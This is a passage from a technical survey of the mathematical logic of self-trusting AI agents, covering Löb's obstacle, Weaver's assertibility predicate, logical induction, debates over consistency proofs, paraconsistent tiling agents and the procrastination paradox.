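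The theory T adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for a natural number that T doesn't specify. For each formula φ(κ), T has the axiom "if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the axiom's conclusion is φ(κ − 1), not φ(κ).

T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 6, then everything T proves is true when κ is 6, which is what the new axioms mean when κ is 7. By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

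The agent takes an action only if T proves that no harm will occur in the next κ steps. To approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule, it reasons as follows:

- If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
- Otherwise, the successor will act only on a proof in T that no harm will occur in the κ steps after it takes over. By the axiom, no harm will occur in the first κ − 1 of them.
- The agent checks the step before the successor takes over for itself, which makes κ steps in all.

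The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no generation loses any strength. An outside observer can conclude that no harm will occur in any number of steps, because T's theorems hold for every value of κ.

The agent can't reach this conclusion itself. T is true when κ is 0, so T doesn't prove that κ is greater than 0, and the agent can't rule out that its guarantee covers no steps. The forum post's variant lets the agent prove that κ is greater than n for each particular n. κ then can't be an ordinary natural number, so the simple argument for soundness no longer applies.

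### Assertible instead of true

Weaver suggests changing what the agent needs to prove before it acts. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that reasons in the agent's own theory and reports that it has proved A. The agent knows that A has a proof but can't conclude A, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

A simple remedy is to let a proof of "A has a proof" permit whatever a proof of A permits. Weaver gives two cases where this isn't enough. The agent may prove "A, or A has a proof" without proving either half. It may also prove that, for every n, A(n) has a proof, without proving that A(n) holds for every n.

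The second case occurs in every consistent theory T that extends PA. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that each A(n) has a proof in T, because either a calculation confirms A(n), or n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and T therefore proves everything. But "A(n) for every n" is the statement that T is consistent, and T can't prove that.

The agent also cannot delete every mention of provability. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to proof turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

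Weaver therefore adds a predicate, written here as Assert(A), which means that A has a perfect rational justification. Its main principles are:

- If A, then Assert(A).
- If "A implies B" and A are both assertible, so is B.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one of the two is.
- "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is.

Weaver leaves out *release*, the principle that if Assert(A), then A. Accepting release would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that rely on release itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain the new predicate, so he does weaken the logic for them, although ordinary arithmetic stays classical.

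These omissions block the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the first principle, but by definition it is also not assertible, so L is false. With release, we could infer from "not L" that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L and contradicts "not L". Without release, the argument stops at "not L".

Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA and forms S⁺ by adding the predicate, its principles, and an axiom stating that S⁺'s other axioms are assertible. He shows that S⁺ can prove that all its theorems are assertible by going through a proof line by line. He also shows that S⁺ proves that "S⁺ is consistent" is assertible. S⁺ first proves that, for every n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and so is the claim that all of them hold.

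Neither result conflicts with Gödel's theorem, because without release S⁺ can't derive consistency from "consistency is assertible". But the lack of release also means that the self-endorsement has little content. Weaver observes that any model of S becomes a model of S⁺ if we count every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, S⁺ never proves that any sentence is not assertible. In his example, S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S and S⁺ are then both consistent, but S⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

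The real assurance comes from a theorem Weaver proves from outside the system. If S is sound, S⁺ proves no false sentence of arithmetic, nor does it prove that any false one is assertible. This supports his *box rule*: whenever A permits an action, Assert(A) permits it too. If S is sound, an agent that follows the rule can act on its assistant's report, and on the weaker kinds of evidence in his two cases, without ever acting on a false sentence of arithmetic.

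Approving a successor is harder, because the agent has to endorse actions it doesn't yet know about. Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible. The predecessor can prove only that the successor's theorems are assertible. It therefore gets "it is assertible that 'the goal is achieved' is assertible", which has one more layer of assertibility than its rule for acting allows.

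Weaver's solution is to require κ₁ layers of the first agent, κ₂ of the second and so on, where each κ is one more than the next. The extra layer brings the successor's condition up to exactly what its predecessor needs. Ordinary natural numbers can't decrease forever, but the theory is consistent because any proof uses only finitely many of the κs. Weaver admits the solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one. He also offers a more cautious option, in which the second agent only proves theorems and leaves the actions to the first.

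### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Some participants in online debates argue that the obstacle was never a real problem, because any agent that acts on its proofs already relies on its logic being sound. A chess program similarly relies on having the right rules, although its code doesn't state that they are right. On this view, an agent should trust another agent's proofs as much as its own, and it needs no theorem to justify doing so.

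Critics reply that the obstacle concerns only proofs the agent hasn't seen. A belief that changes neither the agent's reasoning nor its rule for acting can't help it approve a successor. If the agent added the axiom that its theory L is sound, it would have a stronger theory, L′. It could then approve successors that use L but not successors that use L′, as on the ladder of theories.

Defenders answer that both agents could reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L. This lets an agent trust an assistant's proofs. But to approve a successor, the agent has to use the axiom that L is sound, so its proof isn't in L. A successor that accepts only proofs in L therefore couldn't approve a successor of its own.

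A designer could instead write the permission into the agent's rule, letting the agent build any successor that L proves will follow the same rule. If L is sound, every agent in the line either takes a safe action or builds another agent that follows the rule. The critics are still right that this is a new design, not a new interpretation of Löb's theorem. The agent has no argument for the permission, and the permission gives it no way to judge a successor that follows a different rule.

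### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly.

Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that can express statements about P. Christiano and colleagues show that for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some such P obeys the laws of probability, gives the theory's axioms probability 1, and satisfies this *reflection principle*: if a < P(φ) < b for fractions a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

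P can therefore locate its own probabilities as precisely as we like, but not exactly. Consider the sentence G, "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, say 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.9. That statement implies G, so P(G) would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. P(G) is therefore 1, which makes G false. P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any positive fraction.

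This resembles the ω-inconsistency of the fuzzy theory of truth. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as Hájek and colleagues' proof does, and gives no method for calculating P. No program could even approximate P. P gives provable sentences probability 1 and refutable ones probability 0, so a program that approximated it would always answer, and would answer correctly about the sets A and B in Kleene's proof, which is impossible.

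### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two co-authors, describes beliefs that a program can compute. Bayesians often justify the laws of probability with *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept despite a certain overall loss. Demski explains that this argument assumes the bookmaker sees all the logical consequences of those beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Logical induction requires only that no bettor with limited computing power can exploit the beliefs.

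Each day the program publishes prices for finitely many sentences, and these prices are its probabilities. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a program for any consistent theory that can represent computation. For PA, they prove that it has these properties:

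- The probability of each sentence settles down to a limit. The limit is 1 for theorems and below 1 for everything else, so if PA is consistent, the inductor never approaches certainty that it is.
- For any computable function f, its probability on day n that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1.
- It comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will assign a sentence at least 95% on some later day, it already assigns that sentence at least about 95%, and the error shrinks to nothing as the days go by. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold of 95% with a gradual one, because sentences like G could exploit a sharp one.

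So the inductor trusts its later self without a proof of its own consistency. But the theorem only describes the limit, not how many days the inductor needs before its trust is accurate. Demski stresses that its early beliefs can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that trusts its later beliefs might still want to change how its later self makes decisions. Demski's tiling theorems address this for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

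In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. A robot that rewires itself then does no better than one that pretends to rewire itself and afterwards behaves exactly as the rewired robot would. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the single calculation leaves the agent no later decisions to trust.

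In the more realistic version, the agent chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red this time too, which gives it a reason to modify itself.

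Demski's main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise and that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. It also assumes that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as any option it could then pick. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concedes that the assumption is strong. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent.

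The natural next step is to replace these assumptions with the theorems of logical induction, but Demski reports that this hasn't worked so far. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary in a logical inductor. It also has to consider every state of belief the agent might reach, and a full description of such a state is longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, but a tiling theorem for it is still a conjecture.

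Work from 2026 mostly accepts the obstacle and aims for less than full self-verification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies what a program can decide about a proposed change to an agent, and places its results within the classical limits on computation. It treats the Gödel machine as one kind of checkpoint for such changes. That machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a fixed number of steps. Unlike κ, that number has a definite value, so the agent knows when its guarantee ends, but it has no guarantee about what the successor does after that.

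## What a system's proof of its own consistency is worth

Willard's and Pakhomov's theories prove their own consistency, and the LP theory of a finite model proves its own non-triviality. Meyer claimed that R# proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in R#. But an inconsistent classical system also proves its own consistency, because it proves every sentence. So it is unclear whether such a proof is a reason to trust the system.

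### The case against self-issued proofs

Suppose a designer has 100 candidate systems, all classical, and 10 of them are inconsistent. All 10 prove their own consistency. If the other 90 do too, the designer learns nothing from the proofs. If only 30 of the 90 do, then 10 of the 40 systems with such a proof are inconsistent, so a system with a proof is less trustworthy than the average candidate. Whatever the numbers, the proof never makes a system more trustworthy, because every inconsistent system has one and a consistent system may not. If the systems contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply, no consistent one can prove its own consistency, so any system that does is inconsistent.

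The problem remains even without explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. A paraconsistent system that contains a contradiction doesn't have to prove that it is non-trivial, but a trivial system still proves everything, including its own non-triviality.

A consistent system can also prove false statements about itself. PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" contains all of PA's axioms, so it proves its own inconsistency.

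Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), which shares its title with Meyer's typescript, argues that a system's proof of its own consistency would do little to reassure anyone who doubted the system. Some mathematicians have had such doubts about PA. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said he found neither of two standard consistency proofs for PA convincing. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that even a small fragment of arithmetic was inconsistent. He withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each found the same fatal error.

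### What such a proof can still do

The argument about the 100 systems concerns only whether a proof exists, but a designer who reads the proof may learn more. Someone following Pakhomov's argument, for example, sees that no contradiction can arise because the axioms used in any one proof are true in a finite model. The same steps would be just as convincing in another theory, though, so the assurance comes from the reader's own judgement of them.

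Formalising the argument in the theory itself shows that the argument uses nothing beyond that theory. The logician Sergei Artemov values this, and in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) he describes a theory that someone already accepts as a "trusted core". On the usual view, a person who trusts PA needs a new principle to prove PA consistent, another to prove the enlarged theory consistent, and so on without end. A consistency proof inside PA would make these additions unnecessary. Artemov concedes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory.

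A consistency proof can be worth more if it uses principles that a sceptic accepts for other reasons. Gerhard Gentzen gave the best-known example for PA in the 1930s. He assigned each proof an ordinal, which Chow represents as a list of lists, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would make the ordinals shrink for ever, which is impossible. Apart from that principle, the argument needs only a theory much weaker than PA. This theory and the added principle together are neither weaker nor stronger than PA, and a sceptic can examine the principle separately.

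Meyer's check of the two-number model is also made from outside R#. Anyone can go through the tables without trusting R#, so the assurance doesn't depend on whether R# can formalise the check.

According to Salehi, Detlefsen argued in 2001 that the usual statement of the second theorem obscures the difference between the theory that does the proving and the theory the proof is about, because one theory plays both roles. A requirement that makes sense for one role may not make sense for the other. The roles also call for different levels of trust, since a consistency proof is most useful when the theory that does the proving is less doubtful than the theory it is about.

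### Which formula says "consistent"

The second theorem applies to a particular formula, and PA proves some others that look like statements of its consistency. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a deliberately crude example in which "provable*" means "provable, and not the sentence 0 = 1". PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*, since the definition excludes it. If PA is consistent, the provable* sentences are exactly the provable ones, but PA can't prove that the two coincide.

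Rosser's version is less obviously contrived. A *Rosser proof* of A is a proof of A such that no proof of "not A" has a smaller code. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code p, and PA can prove that no number below p codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a code larger than p, so PA proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof.

An engineer could build an agent that accepts only Rosser proofs. The agent would never accept both A and "not A", even if its axioms were inconsistent. But in that case it might accept A and "if A then B" yet reject B, because a proof of "not B" had a smaller code than any proof of B. Its beliefs would depend on the size of the codes, which has nothing to do with truth.

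In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a mailing-list exchange with Artemov, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck further objects that even Robinson's very weak arithmetic Q proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories. Q can do this whenever the theory's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

In *Arithmetization of Metamathematics in a General Setting* (1960), Solomon Feferman kept the ordinary definition of proof and changed the description of the axioms. In his version, an axiom of PA counts only if the axioms up to and including it, in order of their codes, are consistent. PA proves as follows that no contradiction follows from the axioms that count:

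1. Suppose a contradiction does follow. Its proof uses finitely many axioms, so one of them, a, has the largest code.
2. Since a counts, the axioms up to a are consistent.
3. The proof uses only these axioms, so it cannot end in a contradiction.

If PA is consistent, every axiom of PA counts. PA can prove this for each axiom separately, because it proves that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent. It can't prove the single statement that all its axioms count, since that would imply the standard consistency sentence.

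Feferman's provability predicate satisfies D1 and D2, so by Löb's theorem it must fail D3 if PA is consistent. Rosser's predicate satisfies D1 and must fail at least one of D2 and D3. Most logicians take such failures as a sign that these formulas don't express provability as we ordinarily understand it. Grobner notes that Detlefsen and others have discussed whether the derivability conditions are part of the concept of proof or only one convenient way to formalise it.

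A simpler reason to reject Feferman's formula as a test is that his three-step argument doesn't depend on the axioms being PA's. It works just as well for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1, because the formula leaves out all axioms from the first inconsistency onwards. The argument therefore can't distinguish a consistent system from an inconsistent one.

### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov keeps the standard provability predicate but questions whether consistency should be expressed as a single "for every" sentence. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". The usual consistency sentence is "for every x, C(x)". Artemov instead takes consistency to be the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and he argues that PA proves this list.

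If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) separately, but Artemov asks for a *selector proof* of the whole list. This consists of a program that produces a PA proof of the nth sentence from n, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Mathematicians already use such proofs. When they say that PA proves complete induction, they mean there is a recipe for deriving it for any formula, because no single sentence of PA covers all formulas at once.

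For consistency, the recipe starts with any PA proof D and produces a proof in PA that 0 = 1 is not a line of D:

1. Find an upper limit on the complexity of the formulas in D, measured by how their "for every" and "there is" alternate.
2. Write a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that complexity. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula defines truth for all of arithmetic, but there is one for each level.
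3. D proves each of its own lines, so PA proves them too. PA can therefore prove that every line is true in the sense of step 2.
4. PA proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, so 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

PA can verify that this recipe works for every D, so it proves "for every D, PA proves that D is not a proof of 0 = 1". To conclude "for every D, D is not a proof of 0 = 1", it would need the principle that whatever PA proves is true. The agent in Weaver's example likewise can prove that each A(n) has a proof but not that every A(n) holds.

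More complex proofs need more complex truth formulas. Artemov (2026) explains in *Provability of Consistency* that if all the recipe's proofs used one finite part of PA's axioms, PA could prove the ordinary consistency sentence. He concludes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out only recipes of that kind.

Artemov also argues that the ordinary sentence is too strong. Some models of PA contain infinitely large numbers that satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". These numbers don't code actual proofs, so he regards them as irrelevant to consistency. But mathematicians intend "for every x" to range over the natural numbers, and on that reading the sentence means exactly that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. Similarly, PA's theorem that x + y = y + x also covers the infinitely large numbers in these models, but it is still about ordinary addition.

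Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, said that logicians had long known results of this kind and that he saw no new philosophical insight in Artemov's. The more damaging criticism is that the formal part of a selector proof exists for inconsistent theories too. Artemov gives the example of a sham selector, which turns the reasoning in Weaver's example into a program. The program proves C(n) by calculation if it can, and by explosion if n codes a contradiction. PA can verify that this program always succeeds. In the mailing-list exchange, Heck shows that a fragment of PA proves the corresponding claim about every theory that contains Q, including PA with the axiom 0 = 1.

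Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, gives a general result that Aleksandar Ignjatović first noted. A theory T has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves. So we learn nothing about T from the fact that it has a selector proof of its own consistency. Gadsby, who doesn't take a side on Artemov's interpretation, also lists theorems that PA can prove only by selector proof. One is Goodstein's theorem that certain sequences of numbers, which at first grow enormously, always reach 0. This is a standard example of a natural statement with no ordinary proof in PA, so saying that PA "proves" its own consistency in Artemov's sense relies on a more generous notion of proof.

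Artemov replies that a consistency proof also needs an informal mathematical argument, which he calls *contentual*. The four-step recipe has such an argument, unlike the sham selector. Heck answers that Artemov's preferred proof is just an informal version of the same weak claim. Artemov responds that the standard view also relies on informal judgement to choose the usual consistency sentence over Rosser's. He is right about that, but the usual sentence is false for every inconsistent theory, whereas even the four-step recipe works for PA with the axiom 0 = 1 added.

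Artemov is right that the contentual argument fails if the theory is inconsistent, because the argument relies on axioms that can't all be true. But someone who believes the axioms may not notice. Gottlob Frege believed the axioms of his system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. In 1901, Frege could have accepted an argument that his axioms were consistent because they were true.

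Grobner makes the informal requirement more precise by requiring the selector to find the finite set of axioms that D uses and then produce a proof, in the theory, that this set is consistent. He shows that ZF, the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice, has such a selector, as does every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA and has a suitable list of axioms. This excludes the sham selector but doesn't separate good theories from bad. PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 qualifies, since it can "prove" any finite set of axioms consistent. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" also qualifies, so it has both a selector proof of its consistency and an ordinary proof of its inconsistency.

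Artemov's result gives an agent a recipe for proving that any particular derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. He claims that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. But Grobner points out that selector proofs don't yield the general principle "if A has a proof, then A", so the Löbian obstacle remains.

### When "not provable" excludes nothing

A consistency statement is a claim that something is *not* provable, so its value depends on what "not" means in the system. Meyer's complaint about "not" was that PA proves too few statements of unprovability. He added that nobody built PA to describe itself, and that logicians interpret its sentences about numbers as statements about proofs.

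A paraconsistent system can prove false statements about its own theorems. For example, the LP theory of a finite model proves that its Gödel sentence is not a theorem, although the sentence is one. The theory also proves that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, which is true, but we can't tell from the proofs alone which of the two statements to believe.

In R#, "0 = 1 has no proof" means only that if 0 = 1 had a proof, then 0 ≠ 0. A classical reader rejects 0 ≠ 0 as absurd and concludes that 0 = 1 has no proof, but a reader who tolerates a contradiction in arithmetic has no reason to conclude this from the sentence alone.

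A paraconsistent logician might want to say that a sentence is *only* true, or *only* false. Defining "only true" as "true and not false" doesn't help if "not" tolerates contradictions, because the sentence might still be false as well. Suppose we add an operator X to the paraconsistent logic LP. When A is only false, X(A) is only true, and in every other case X(A) is only false. If the language also has a truth predicate that gives "A is true" the same value as A, we can form a sentence S that means X("S is true"). If S is only true, or both true and false, then X makes it only false. If S is only false, then X makes it only true. No value works for S, so a language with such a truth predicate cannot contain X.

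Arithmetic without a truth predicate avoids this paradox, and some paraconsistent logics can express exclusion in it. In Tedder's A3, "A → 0 = 1" behaves exactly like X(A) in any model where 0 = 1 is false and not also true. But that conditional obeys modus ponens and contraction. If the derivability conditions also hold for it, Löb's theorem applies, and a theory that proves "if 0 = 1 is a theorem, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. A negation strong enough for the consistency statement to rule out a proof of 0 = 1 can therefore bring back the limit the weaker logic was supposed to avoid.

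Graham Priest responds by distinguishing *rejecting* a claim from asserting its negation. Rejecting A does exclude believing it. Rejection lets a logician express disagreement, but it is something people do with sentences, so it cannot appear inside a formal proof. An agent's designer could build the same distinction into its program, for example as a rule never to act on a certain sentence. The agent would then be safe because of the rule, not because of anything it had proved about itself.

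### The logic of the reassuring proof

Many proofs that a weakened system is non-trivial use classical logic. The collapsing lemma starts from the ordinary model of arithmetic, Hájek and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, and Meyer's proof that R## is negation-consistent is not constructive. A classical logician can accept these results, but for someone who considers classical logic unreliable, the reason to trust the weaker system depends on rules they reject.

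One defence is that classical rules are safe wherever no contradictions arise. This is plausible for Meyer's two-number model, since nobody expects a contradiction about a table with 27 rows. It is less plausible for proofs that use infinite sets, because the paradoxes of set theory are a main reason some logicians adopted paraconsistent logic.

In *Paraconsistent Metatheory* (2022), Badia, Weber and Patrick Girard try to do without classical logic altogether. They work in a set theory with naive comprehension and use a paraconsistent logic that also lacks contraction. They recover versions of some basic theorems about first-order logic, including completeness (in its classical form, whatever is true in every model has a proof) and compactness (a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one). These versions need restrictions and extra assumptions, and Badia, Weber and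 Girard warn that the change of logic may alter what the theorems mean.

Their work counts against the charge that paraconsistent logicians must rely on classical mathematics when they study logic. But their theorems are about logic in general and don't show that any particular arithmetic is non-trivial. A non-triviality proof in the same framework would also inherit the problem with "not", since it could establish that 0 = 1 is not a theorem without ruling out that it is also a theorem. Shapiro's objection to Priest shows that this is a real possibility, because his theory proves both that a particular number codes a derivation and that it doesn't.

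### What would settle the dispute

A better consistency sentence would not help, because a trivial system proves every sentence and so passes any test of the form "the system proves this sentence". It also passes tests that ask for a program together with a proof that the program works. Useful evidence has to show, from outside the system, that there is something the system does *not* prove.

Artemov's view could be tested on an inconsistent theory whose axioms look plausible. If the contentual argument for its consistency failed at a step a careful reader could identify without knowing about the contradiction, the argument would provide some support for consistency beyond our confidence in the axioms. But in Artemov's recipe, the only failure is that some axiom is false.

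The test for the relevant and paraconsistent schools would be to prove, using only principles their critics also accept, that a useful arithmetic doesn't prove some specified false claims. Meyer has done this for false equations in R#, but not for the claims that matter most to software, such as the false claim that a controller never jams.

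## Whether an agent can act on proofs in a weakened logic

A system that tolerates contradictions can prove both that an action will succeed and that it will fail, so an agent can't decide what to do from its proofs alone. The most direct attempt to design an agent around such a system is *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, which the user IAFF-User-4 posted to an AI alignment forum in April 2015. The post linked to a file on GitHub, and only the discussion beneath it survives on the forum.

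### The paraconsistent tiling agent

The agent reasons in PA⋆, an arithmetic based on Priest's three-valued logic LP. It takes an action a if PA⋆ proves "a → G", where G is its goal. PA⋆ proves a truth schema for its own sentences and the trust principle "if φ has a proof in PA⋆, then φ" for every φ. By Löb's theorem, a consistent classical agent can't have this principle. Because PA⋆ proves it, a parent and a successor that both use PA⋆ seem able to trust each other without moving to weaker theories.

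Löb's proof already fails in PA⋆ at step 3, which infers B from A and A → B, because LP lacks modus ponens as a rule. When a commenter asked which step fails, IAFF-User-4 replied that some step must, because PA⋆ is non-trivial and proves the trust principle, and offered two guesses. The first was that LP might lack the law "if A and A → B, then B", but this is a classical tautology, and all classical tautologies are valid in LP. The second was that the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof might not exist, but the diagonal lemma supplies it in any arithmetic that can code its own formulas.

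The parent needs some of the inferences that are invalid in LP. From the successor's code it can prove "if the successor does b, then □Safe(b)", and the trust principle gives "□Safe(b) → Safe(b)". But in LP the parent can't combine these to conclude that if the successor does b, then b is safe. If □Safe(b) is both true and false, both premises are at least true even when the successor does b and b is unsafe. The parent can conclude only that if the successor does b, then either b is safe or □Safe(b) is both true and false.

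The same commenter asked whether an extension of LP with a better conditional would work. IAFF-User-4 warned that any conditional that obeys contraction would bring back Curry's paradox, but suggested the conditional of RM3, which does obey it. In RM3, "A → 0 = 1" behaves exactly like the operator X, which expresses that A is only false, so adding this conditional would conflict with the truth schema.

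### Does a proof of success mean success?

Another commenter on *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* asked when a proof of "a → G" guarantees that the agent achieves G. Perhaps every sentence of some simple kind that PA⋆ proves is true, such as every Π₁ sentence (a claim that every number has some checkable property). If not, the commenter asked whether the agent would do any better than one that uses PA plus an axiom stating the enlarged theory's own consistency. That theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could justify anything.

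We can get an answer from the trust principle, though the discussion doesn't contain one. Let S be the sentence "if the agent does a, then G", and suppose the agent does a exactly when PA⋆ proves S. We can then write "the agent does a" as □S.

1. S is "□S → G", which in LP means "not □S, or G".
2. The trust principle for S is "□S → S", which means "not □S, or S".
3. Writing out the S at the end gives "not □S, or not □S, or G". The repetition makes no difference, so this is S again.
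4. So the trust principle for S is itself a proof of S, and the agent does a.

This works for any action and any goal. Löb's proof would then derive G from S and □S by modus ponens, which LP blocks. But the agent acts on S, so it never needs a proof of G. Giving up modus ponens keeps PA⋆ non-trivial, but the agent can still justify any action, just like the agent with the inconsistent theory.

The argument also settles the question about Π₁ sentences. If G is 0 = 1, S amounts to the claim that no number codes a proof of S. PA⋆ proves S, so the claim is false.

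IAFF-User-4 maintained that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent. But the agent's own actions are among the exceptions. In any model of PA⋆ where G is only false, S can be at least true only if "the agent does a" is both true and false.

### Two rules for acting

The discussion also considered an action that PA⋆ proves will both achieve G and not achieve it. The draft suggested that the agent could respond "upon realizing the contradiction". A commenter pointed out that nothing in the agent realises anything, because it only searches for a proof of "a → G" and acts if it finds one. A designer who wants a different response has to write a different rule:

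| Success is provable | Failure is provable | "Act if success is provable" | "Act if success is provable and failure is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | acts | acts |
| yes | yes | acts | does not act |
| no | yes | does not act | does not act |
| no | no | does not act | does not act |

For both the controller that never jams and the one that jams at step 2, the LP theory of the model with numbers 0, 1, 2 and T proves that the controller jams and that it never jams. An agent that wants a controller that never jams would therefore switch on both under the simple rule and neither under the cautious rule, although only one of them is safe.

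That theory is decidable, so a program could follow either rule. In most useful systems, a program can list the theorems but can't decide whether an arbitrary statement is one, so no program can always tell whether failure is unprovable. For example, suppose a fails exactly when some program p halts, and the system proves that a fails exactly when it does. Testing whether failure is unprovable would then require solving the halting problem.

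The derivation of S still works under the cautious rule, which adds "and failure is not provable" to the agent's original rule. PA⋆ therefore still proves "a → G" for every action and goal, so the agent will do anything that it can't prove will fail.

A commenter suggested building the test into the sentence to be proved, so that the agent acts if PA⋆ proves "(a → G) and not (a → not G)". The commenter doubted this would work, because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. IAFF-User-4 replied that the condition just requires success to be *only true*, which is one of LP's values, and concluded that paraconsistent agents should adopt the condition.

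The truth tables support the commenter. If a is only true and G is both true and false, then "a → G", "a → not G" and "not (a → not G)" are all both true and false. The whole condition is therefore at least true in the case it was meant to exclude.

The condition also requires the agent to predict its own action, because in LP "not (a → not G)" is equivalent to "a and G". A classical agent could use Löb's theorem to make this prediction. Once it has proved "a → G", it knows that a proof of "a and G" would make it do a and so achieve G, and by Löb's theorem "a and G" is therefore provable. An agent using PA⋆ can't find the proof this way, because PA⋆ was designed so that Löb's theorem fails.

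### The procrastination paradox

In the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts its future selves never presses a button, because at each step it expects a later self to press it. Fallenstein and Soares formalise this with an agent whose fallback policy is to press. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has whatever utility the agent's next choice has. If the agent trusts its theory, it can prove that its next choice will be at least as good as the fallback, so it concludes that waiting also has utility 1. It can repeat this proof at every step and so wait forever.

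The paradox still arises in PA⋆. If a is "wait" and G is "the button gets pressed eventually", the agent can use the four-step derivation to prove "a → G" every time it considers waiting.

The paradox also affects agents that pass control through an endless series of different theories. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend PA. If each theory proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large numbers. In such a model, "the button gets pressed at some step" can be true because of a step whose number is infinitely large, which no agent ever reaches.

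*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same problem in agents that use a reflective oracle instead of formal proofs. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can consult it. Each agent must press the button unless the oracle predicts with certainty that a later agent will. The oracle can consistently make this prediction at every step even though no agent ever presses the button, because each prediction depends only on the next one.

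One commenter in that discussion attributes the paradox to an induction with no base case, which can't arise if every line of successors must end. Another finds it hard to take the paradox seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems that seem unlikely to occur in practice. That objection is fair when the agent can put off pressing the button forever. But the derivation for PA⋆ doesn't need an infinite future, because it gives the agent a proof that any single action will achieve any goal.

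Some of the weaker forms of self-trust avoid the paradox. On the ladder of theories, where each agent trusts only the level below, an agent that starts at level 7 can put off pressing the button at most seven times. With parametric polymorphism, the agent waits only if it can prove that the button will be pressed within the next κ steps. That claim is false when κ is 0, and the agent's theory is true for that value, so the theory can't prove the claim and the agent presses the button.

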